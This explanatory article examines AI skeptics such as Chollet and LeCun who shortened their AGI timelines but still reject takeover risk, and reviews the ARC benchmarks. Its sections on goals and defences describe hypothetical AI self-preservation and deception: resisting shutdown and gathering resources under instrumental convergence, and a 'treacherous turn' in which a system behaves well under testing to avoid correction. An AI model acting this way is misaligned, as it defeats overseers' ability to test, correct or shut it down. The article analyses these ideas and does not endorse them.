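# AI skeptics who shortened their AGI timelines but still reject takeover risk

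## The argument from human-level AI to takeover

Since 2022, several prominent skeptics of superintelligent machines have moved up their estimates of when AI will match humans in general ability. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, is the clearest case. These skeptics still deny that such machines might seize control from humans, a danger that other researchers take very seriously. Whether the two opinions are consistent depends on the argument for that danger, which has several parts, only one of which concerns when human-level AI will arrive.

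### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with roughly the general abilities of a human. More precise definitions vary, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the definition behind it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom has in mind a machine with common sense that can learn, reason and plan well across many kinds of problem. The expert surveys he reports define it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Neither definition requires the machine to be conscious. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), measures intelligence purely by behaviour, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. "Human-level AI", the term that the computer scientist Yann LeCun prefers, is a near-synonym of AGI.

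A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. A careful timeline spreads probability over many years. In Bostrom's combined surveys, the experts' median estimates were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, though he warned that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, and much of the recent argument about timelines is about how capable LLMs can become.

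Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Existential risk is broader, covering the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future, from any cause. Conditional risk is the probability of takeover given that human-level AI has arrived, which leaves open when or whether it will arrive.

### Four links

The case for worry is a chain:

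1. Arrival. Someone builds human-level AI.
2. Explosion. Human-level AI soon leads to systems far more capable than any person.
3. Unintended goals. Those systems pursue goals that people did not intend.
4. Failed defences. People cannot detect the problem, correct it or stop the systems in time.

Each link in the argument presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of each link's probability given the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is certain that human-level AI will arrive and gives each of the three remaining links an even chance once the earlier ones hold. The risk of takeover is then ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. If the chance of an explosion is only 2% and the other numbers stay the same, the risk falls to 0.5%. A skeptic can therefore consider takeover unlikely by confidently rejecting one link, provided that takeover can't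 happen without it.

Parts of this argument are old. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would before long outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Bostrom's book combined these parts into the version that most people now defend or attack. Its subject is superintelligence, which Brundage (2015), in a review for *Futures*, defines as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually every area.

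### From human level to far beyond it

The explosion link comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper (1966 in some bibliographies) by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

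Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, although people now quote the passage as a warning. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough" to tell its makers how to control it. Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before this condition, even though most of the later debate is about it.

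Chalmers recast Good's reasoning as numbered premises so that opponents could see exactly which claims they could deny. The premises are that human-level AI will arrive before long, that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after, and that soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His time limits are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Each premise also makes an exception for what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of will to continue, or active prevention.

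Chalmers adds a separate argument about speed, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so mathematically, infinitely many generations fit into that time. Chalmers acknowledges that this is physically impossible, and he argues only that speed and intelligence might far exceed the human range before reaching any physical limit.

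This argument assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which Chalmers states openly and leaves for later discussion. It also assumes that improvements stay reasonably large. Good's reasoning leads to a sequence of ever better machines, but their total improvement could still be limited. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

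Bostrom thought AI would probably pass quickly from human level to superintelligence, like a train rushing through "Humanville Station" without stopping. The experts in his surveys were less confident of a fast transition, with a median estimate of a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. A faster transition would leave people less time to notice a problem and respond.

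### Goals and defences

Bostrom's earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), gives a two-part explanation of why a very capable machine might want things people did not ask for. The first part is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which does not guarantee kindness or good sense about what is worth pursuing. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom says in a note that it does not make it easy in practice to give a machine a chosen goal. He suspects that a machine with a simple, pointless goal would be easier to build than one with human values. He wrote that well before today's large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so his guess about ease deserves less weight now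 than the thesis itself.

The other half is instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system whose only goal is to calculate as many decimals of pi as it can has reason to resist being switched off or redirected to another task, since either would stop the calculation. It also has reason to acquire more computers and electricity, which would let it calculate more decimals. People own those resources and can reach the switch, so pursuing these intermediate goals can bring the system into conflict with them. The argument doesn't assume malice, and most of the reasoning still applies if the goal is to make paperclips or cure cancer.

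Bostrom avoids calling these tendencies "drives", the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's term, because the word suggests an inner urge. He points out that many people have a reason to file a tax return without feeling any urge to do so.

An AI with a modest goal could still seek large amounts of resources. Bostrom considers a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check the count, and then to check its checks, as long as this didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. The argument depends heavily on the machine being a relentless maximiser that will use any amount of resources to become slightly more certain. Whether AI systems have to be like that is one of the main points in dispute.

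Bostrom also concedes that an agent may find additional resources not worth acquiring, and that an agent among rivals of similar power faces strategic complications that nobody fully understands. The incentive to acquire unlimited resources is therefore strongest for a single superintelligence with no serious competitor. An intelligence explosion is the most likely way to get one, so rejecting the explosion also weakens, but does not remove, the case for dangerous goals. Gallow, a philosopher who has examined instrumental convergence using decision theory, quotes the conclusion Bostrom drew from it: "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe".

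That conclusion still depends on human defences failing. The intuitive case is the "gorilla problem" posed by Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and recounted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have little control over what happens to them. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) add that control might pass quite suddenly from humans to machines that may not share human values.

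Bostrom argues that engineers could test such a system before releasing it and still miss the danger. He illustrates this with a story about a "treacherous turn", which the web page *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints. For years, smarter AI proves safer, with automated cars crashing less and military robots doing less collateral damage. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sealed environment, find that it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, and release it. But a system with bad goals and enough foresight would also behave well while it was weak, since bad behaviour would get it shut down or altered, so the researchers could not tell it from a safe system by its good behaviour in the test.

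The turn can happen even if the system did not plan it from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, a system's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time, the best available method is to be useful and pleasant. Then the system becomes able to work out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable.

If a dangerous system and a safe one would pass the same tests, passing them proves little, and a long record of well-behaved machines is weaker evidence of safety than common sense would suggest. A critic can fairly object that little could disconfirm such a hypothesis. A defender can reply that there could be evidence besides behaviour in tests, since researchers might learn to inspect a system's internal workings or catch weaker systems clumsily attempting the same thing.

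### A version without the explosion

Not every version of the argument needs all four links. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he wrote in 2021 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives six premises that must all come true by 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents, meaning agents whose goals match what people intend, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) the problem grows until humanity is wholly disempowered; and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six would hold at about 5%.

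None of Carlsmith's six premises mentions an intelligence explosion. Many powerful, badly aligned agents, widely deployed because they are useful, could take over without one. Someone who accepts human-level AI but rejects takeover risk because they find an explosion implausible has therefore answered the four-link chain but not Carlsmith's argument.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches its claims to Carlsmith's, lists the arrival of the relevant systems "in the not-too-distant future" as a precondition. Misalignment, power-seeking and disempowerment are separate claims, each with its own evidence.

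### Denying the links together

The people who built the argument generally did not think AGI was near. Chalmers and Bostrom were concerned about what would happen after it arrived. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Bostrom thought the experts he surveyed put too little probability on late arrival dates. He also thought an extremely good or extremely bad outcome was more likely than they did, and that the danger deserved the utmost seriousness even if its probability was only moderately small.

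Skeptics in the late 2010s usually denied that human-level AI would arrive, at least in the near future, and also rejected the later steps in the argument for takeover. Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was implausible. In the same year Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale for machines to move up. While human-level AI seemed remote, nobody had much reason to ask how well these objections would hold up if it were near.

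Advances in large language models have led some AI skeptics to expect human-level AI fairly soon, so they can no longer reject takeover risk on the grounds that such AI is far off. They need another reason to deny that human-level AI will lead to far more capable systems, that those systems will pursue goals of their own, or that people will fail to stop them.

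## Who moved their dates, and by how much

### Chollet

Chollet made the clearest revision. In August 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time left until AGI from about ten years to about five, because some models had begun to adapt to a problem while solving it. Counting from that month, his expected date moved from about 2035 to about 2030. If he made the older estimate a year or so earlier, the shift was closer to four years, from about 2034 to about 2030.

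In March 2026 he gave 2030 or the early 2030s. Five years from August 2025 is August 2030, so this was the same estimate with some room added on the late side. It can look like a second shortening because his estimates went from "ten years" to "five years" to "2030".

The third statement, Chollet's, is less precise. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI-3. That test, from the ARC Prize foundation that Chollet co-founded, puts an AI system in small game worlds without explaining the rules or the goal. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of another site's story, reported that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and had brought his AGI forecast forward. The article gives no year for the new forecast.

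Chollet's "twice as fast" remark was about progress on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, rather than AGI. In his post, as users quote it in a Hacker News discussion under a comment by intenex, he recalls being asked at the benchmark's release how long a leading model would need to score near the maximum. He answered about a year. Astra took six months, so progress was "about 2x faster than I anticipated". The quoted post doesn't support applying the same factor to his AGI estimate, which would halve the roughly four years between March 2026 and 2030 and give a date of 2028. It does say that the speed of progress will surprise many people, which is consistent with an earlier AGI date, but it doesn't give one.

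Chollet's one-year forecast also depended on how hard companies worked on the test specifically. Another user in the discussion quotes a February 2026 post in which he warned that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted ARC-AGI-3 as they had its predecessor. Some of the surprise may therefore reflect effort aimed at one test, which is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. But according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said when the best models still scored below 1% that any rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI. Astra produced one, and ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 show models from three companies above 97%. Given his earlier statement, he could hardly have left his forecast unchanged.

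Chollet's definition of AGI explains why a test of unfamiliar games could change his timeline. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given a system's prior knowledge and practice. Even great skill at a familiar task counts for little by this measure. According to The Decoder, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones to unmapped places. After an earlier OpenAI model did well on the first ARC test in December 2024, he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

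On that criterion, a near-perfect score on one test does not settle whether a system is AGI, since someone may still devise another test. ARC Prize likewise said of Astra that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Chollet's co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that they did not yet have the evidence to call it AGI. So in September 2026 Chollet's date was nearer than before, but still in the future.

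*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published in October 2026, repeats Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. Chollet said this in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, before either of his shorter estimates. He was estimating how much time the industry had lost by concentrating on language models and publishing less research, not how much time remained, although the "five to 10 years" in the headline could easily be mistaken for a forecast.

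### LeCun

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to start his own company, has given only loose estimates and has never announced a shorter timeline as Chollet did. In June 2023 he told the BBC and other reporters that machines would become more intelligent than people, but that this was years if not decades away. In March 2024 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. In October 2024 he wrote on X that it would take "several years if not a decade".

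The far end of LeCun's range drops from "decades" to "a decade" in the sixteen months between the first and last of these statements, which on their own look like a revision. The middle statement, however, gives a later date than the first and a much later one than the last. He may have changed his mind twice within a year and a half, but more likely he has a vague and fairly wide distribution in mind and emphasises different parts of it depending on whom he is answering.

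The October 2024 post supports the second reading. LeCun was responding to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written of "a few thousand days". LeCun calculated that this meant roughly six to nine years and concluded that they did not disagree. He ruled out only the next year or two, and added that it could take much longer and that AI almost always takes longer than people expect.

Altman had been writing about superintelligence, though, and LeCun about human-level AI. If they gave the same number of years for these different achievements, they disagreed, because Altman would have to expect human-level AI sooner than LeCun does, or else expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately. LeCun thinks the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will be gradual.

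LeCun also dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialised, so a machine that matches it shouldn't be called "general". He uses "human-level AI" to mean the full range of human abilities, including understanding the physical world, lasting memory and planning. This is a broader requirement than Chollet's, which concerns the ability to learn. A system could do well at unfamiliar puzzles on a screen and still lack the grasp of everyday physics that LeCun wants.

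People sometimes confuse another of LeCun's forecasts with these. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that something better would replace the current approach to language models within three to five years. The replacement might be an early step towards human-level AI, but he did not say that it would be human-level AI.

Some wikis credit LeCun with an estimate of more than fifty years. None of the statements above fits that figure, and the one from October 2024 contradicts it. Comparing "50+ years" with "several years if not a decade" would therefore suggest a large revision that LeCun never made.

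### Kelly

Kelly shares Chollet's doubts about an intelligence explosion, but he does not seem to have shortened his timeline as Chollet did. His 2017 *Wired* essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, contains no year for human-level AI that he could later have brought forward, and there is no clear later statement in which he shortens an estimate.

Kelly thinks intelligence has many dimensions, so machines can overtake people on one in 1997 and on another in 2026 while remaining far behind on a third. On this view, AI does not reach "human level" on any particular day. He can therefore accept that AI has improved much faster than he expected without revising a timeline, because he never had one for human-level AI.

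### Skeptics who stayed where they were

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford asked prominent researchers for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, said 2200.

On 1 January 2018 he also published a list of dated predictions on his blog, promising to check them every year until 2050. He thought a robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048. He predicted that a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence in the way a six-year-old understands it, would come "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. These conditions are demanding, but unlike Chollet's they concern bodies and social understanding, so progress in mathematics or programming barely affects them.

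Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, objects to the question of when AGI will arrive. In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he separated "human-imitative AI" from systems that extend what people can do, such as search engines, and from networks of data and devices that make medicine or transport work better. He thought human-imitative AI was very far off but gave no year. He also argued that it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the other two, so the most important engineering problems did not depend on it. Someone who holds this view has little reason to update a timeline.

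Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, has usually said that AGI, defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, is decades away. At a Y Combinator event in June 2025, he called AGI overhyped and said that for a long time there would be many things people can do that AI cannot.

Ng suspects that companies reach early AGI dates by lowering the standard, and in January 2026 he proposed a test to hold them to it. A judge chooses several days of work for a candidate with a computer, a browser and a video-call program, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking real calls with feedback. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. A user in the Hacker News discussion quotes Altman describing AGI as the equivalent of a median human whom a company could hire as a remote co-worker. Both descriptions involve remote work, but an AI could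 match a median worker years before it matches a skilled one.

The day Astra came out, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that it appeared to be a genuine advance. He felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the game worlds, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. He gave no date for AGI, but said that success on the ARC tests does not prove AGI and that he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

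Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared that AGI had arrived. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus replied that Huang had given neither a definition nor enough evidence, and estimated that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria. Marcus had drawn these up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage for a bet about whether AI would meet eight of them by the end of 2027. Some of the criteria, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, are so hard that an ordinary, generally intelligent person could fail all of them.

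Unlike the others, Marcus takes the dangers seriously. In the same post, he worried about what new risks Astra might bring and doubted that the world was ready. He also denies that AGI is here, which makes his position roughly the reverse of Chollet's.

### Time until what?

These dates differ partly because the people giving them use different definitions. Chollet's 2030 and Brooks's 2200 are 170 years apart, but a machine could learn new computer tasks as efficiently as a person long before a robot understands people as well as a child does. The two dates still conflict, because Brooks was answering a question about human-level AI in general, but the disagreement is smaller than 170 years.

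Comparisons with people who expect danger have the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR had led many people to reconsider their forecasts, lists several things a "timeline" can measure, including the time until a system has certain capabilities, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until AI systems have visibly taken over. He notes that people now typically forecast some form of superintelligence. Chollet's 2030 is a date for capabilities well short of that, so it is not the same prediction as someone else's 2030 for superintelligence.

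Mowshowitz also complains that many of the November 2026 revisions came from people who should have changed their minds months earlier, because the evidence was already public. This is a good reason not to read too much into the timing of any revision, including Chollet's, since people may announce a change long after the evidence persuaded them or should have.

| Person | Date | Statement | What it refers to | Source |
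|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 2017 | No year | Rejects a single human level | *Wired* essay |
| Brooks | 2018 | 2200, as an even chance | Human-level AI | Ford's book |
| Jordan | 2018 | Very far off, no year | Imitation of human intelligence | His essay |
| LeCun | June 2023 | Years if not decades | Machines more intelligent than people | Remarks to the BBC and others |
| LeCun | March 2024 | At least a decade, probably much more | Human-level AI | Fridman's podcast |
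| LeCun | October 2024 | Several years if not a decade, with a long tail | Human-level AI | His post on X |
| Ng | June 2025 | People will keep many advantages for a long time | Any intellectual task a person can do | Y Combinator talk |
| Chollet | August 2025 | About five years, down from about ten | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | His own statement |
| Chollet | March 2026 | 2030 or the early 2030s | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | His own statement |
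| Chollet | September 2026 | Earlier than before, no year | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | Pixel Magazine |
| Marcus | September 2026 | Not yet, no year | Ten criteria agreed with Brundage | Marcus; Diario TI |

### Explicit, loose and absent revisions

A revision is explicit when someone gives an old estimate and a new one and says the new one replaces the old. Only Chollet's August 2025 statement meets this standard. His September 2026 revision was reported secondhand and is explicit at most about the direction of the change.

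LeCun revised his timeline only in a loose sense. His wording in October 2024 allowed for AGI to arrive earlier than his wording in March had, but he presented this as what he had thought all along, and he still left room for a much later date.

No revision is on record for Kelly, Jordan, Ng, Brooks or Marcus. Brooks and Ng gave late estimates and have not clearly withdrawn them. The other three never gave a date. Any of the five may still have changed their private expectations, and Marcus's praise for Astra suggests that he, at least, has been surprised.

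On the public record, Chollet is the main example of a skeptic who shortened his timeline and still rejects takeover risk, and LeCun is a weaker one. Two people are too few to show a trend among skeptics.

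## The view that language models are a detour

Chollet and LeCun both think that large language models are useful but are not the road to human-level AI. In 2024 Chollet called them an off-ramp, and LeCun told students who wanted to build human-level AI to work on something else. If they are right, better chatbots are weak evidence that AGI is near. Yet Chollet moved his AGI estimate earlier because of what systems built on language models had begun to do, so it matters what he thought language models lacked.

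### Skill that engineers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that a person who plays chess well must have a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing the game, and could probably learn other things too. A chess program's skill isn't evidence of the same ability, because its designers may have written the knowledge in or let it practise on more games than a person could play in a lifetime. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, Chollet says, engineers can give a system any level of skill at a chosen task, and that skill then largely reflects their own intelligence. He therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills it doesn't yet have.

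Language models are an extreme case of skill that comes from training data. They train on far more text than anyone could read, so a model that passes an exam may be recombining answers to similar questions. Chollet's criticism applies to plain language models, which learn to predict text and then stay fixed while they answer. He thinks they can retrieve patterns from their training and fill in the gaps between them, but fail on tasks unlike anything they have seen, even easy ones. More text and bigger models would therefore add skill without making the system a better learner. In the 2024 interview in which he blamed OpenAI for delaying AGI, he complained that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for other research.

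### How one puzzle works

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a test he hoped nobody could pass just by spending more money. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

In one task, the first grid in each example has green lines scattered over a black background. In the second grid, every black area enclosed by a green line has turned yellow, while areas with a gap in the border remain black. The solver gets a new grid with lines in other places and must produce the whole answer cell by cell. Nobody states the rule, and the next task has a different one.

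People need no schooling to solve these tasks, which draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together and the difference between inside and outside. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task. Memorised answers don't help, because each task is unique.

The program that won the first public contest, in 2020, scored about 20% with almost no learning. It tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Plain language models did worse. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* gives about 10% for GPT-4.5, one of the largest such models, compared with more than 95% for people.

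### Why Chollet credits adaptation

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply in 2024 because of two methods. Contestants began to use test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's few examples before it answers, and the best of them reached 53.5%. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In December 2024 o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. Chollet classes both methods as test-time adaptation because the system changes how it works to suit each problem.

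His case for adaptation over scale rests on the order of events. From 2019 to 2024, companies made their models enormously larger, but scores on ARC hardly moved. Once models began to adapt, scores jumped within a year. The foundation adds that plain language models were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after further years of growth.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes each. In early tests, GPT-4.5 scored 0% and o3 only 1–2%. Later that year, a team from Nvidia won the annual contest with 24%, using test-time training on a model with four billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The team had trained the model on artificial puzzles made for the purpose, so this isn't a clean experiment, but the larger models clearly didn't fail for lack of size.

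The evidence supports the claim that adaptation was necessary, but not the stronger claim that scale was irrelevant. OpenAI's reasoning models are large language models with further training, and nobody has shown that the reasoning would work as well on a weak base model. The gain from 75.7% to 87.5% came from using more computing to produce the answers, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes as a second scaling paradigm.

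Still, it explains why Chollet moved his date. He considered the ability to adapt essential, and he had thought the industry was putting its money into models that lacked it. When the leading companies were selling models that could adapt, years earlier than he had expected, he halved his estimate. His theory had already implied that this kind of evidence should change his mind.

### How far to trust the scores

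By early 2026 reasoning models had nearly achieved full marks on ARC-AGI-1 and made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that some of this success came from practice on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model has practised on so many puzzles that any secret test puzzle resembles one of them.

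The foundation offers one piece of evidence from its own testing of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC's colour code does. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, though it doesn't show how much of the score depended on that material or whether Google meant to include it.

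A model may solve a puzzle without cheating and still not have learned its rule as a reusable skill. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether models that solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can also use its rule in closely related ways. If intelligence is efficiency, accuracy alone is also an incomplete measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on all the ARC tests, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

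### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with unexplained games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to sixteen colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to explore, try to work out the rules and the goal, and then carry out a plan over several increasingly difficult levels.

The scoring rewards quick learning. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI used, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and blind trial and error scores almost nothing.

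To make practice less useful, the foundation kept most of the games secret and made them unlike the public ones. Its early tests had shown that scores achieved with specialised help can be very misleading. Software that researchers had built around a few public games raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

| Test | System | Score | Source |
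|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner, 2020 | About 20% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4.5 | About 10% | The Decoder |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Test-time training, 2024 | 53.5% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, December 2024 | 75.7% to 87.5% | OpenAI and ARC Prize's announcement |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, 2025 | 1–2% | The Decoder |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2025 | 24% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, at release | 0.5% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
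| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | 7.8% | The Next Web |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | The Next Web |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider harness | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and its only memory is the notes a model writes for itself. The provider harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. The fair figures for comparing Astra with its predecessor are 7.8% and 62.7%. The higher score seems more informative about what Astra can do, since human players also remember their thinking from one move to the next, and nobody regards that as outside help.

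The comparison with people also comes from the provider harness. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median among players who finished the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. Instead, models tended either to not understand a game at all or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as people do.

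One of ARC Prize's less publicised results complicates Chollet's account. Astra scored 96.7% in the provider harness with its reasoning setting switched to "none". It could still see its earlier moves and their outcomes, so it may have been adapting as it played. But even if long chains of reasoning were decisive in 2024, a model with Astra's training hardly needed them for these games two years later.

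People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if the set still has the 55 games it had at release. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. But Chollet's definition is about how much experience a learner needs, and Astra was ahead by that standard.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun's objection is more about how language models work than how they score on tests. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, each depending on the pieces before it. LeCun thinks such a system has no proper model of the physical world, no lasting memory and no real ability to plan, and that training it on more text will not provide them.

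One of LeCun's arguments compares how much data language models and children take in. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he estimated that a leading model trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person some 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes deliver around 20 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly fifty times as much. LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the world comes from watching it and acting in it.

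However, most of those bytes repeat each other, since one moment looks much like the next, and people blind from birth understand the world well with far less of this data. LeCun answers that repetition is useful, because a learner can only predict what comes next if the world has regularities. That is fair, but the repetition also means that the fifty-fold gap in bytes is not a fifty-fold gap in knowledge.

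He has also argued that errors must pile up. If each piece of text has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* pieces has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of staying on course. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 37% for an answer of 100 pieces and less than 1% for one of 500. The formula holds only if a model never notices a mistake and goes back. Reasoning models often do, so this formula isn't what limits them. The ARC games are long enough to test the point. ARC Prize quotes notes from one game in which Astra was still tracking its position and what it was carrying at frame 708.

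LeCun's alternative is a family of designs called joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPA). A JEPA system watches video with parts hidden and learns to predict a summary of what is missing. Because it does not predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact flutter of leaves. To act, it predicts the outcomes of several sequences of actions and chooses the one that comes closest to its goal. Meta reported in June 2025 that a version trained on over a million hours of video, plus 62 hours of robot footage, could guide a robot arm to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, the company LeCun started after leaving Meta, is pursuing the same idea.

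Astra's results count against the broadest form of LeCun's claim. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for objects and plans, which is a world model in the ordinary sense. But the games are small and simple, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. LeCun has in mind settings like a kitchen, where a robot can't rely on that.

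### Whether the thesis could fail

Critics of Chollet naturally complain that whenever a system succeeds, he can say it is no longer a plain language model, so no success is ever credited to language models. People have long made a similar complaint about AI skeptics, who always said that whatever a computer had just learned to do was not really thinking.

Chollet answered the older complaint in 2019 by arguing that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, because engineers can always prepare a machine for it. He made one exception, for the task of acquiring new skills across a broad range of other tasks. His argument defends dismissing chess programs well, but it is much less useful for dismissing success on ARC, because ARC was his attempt to build such a task.

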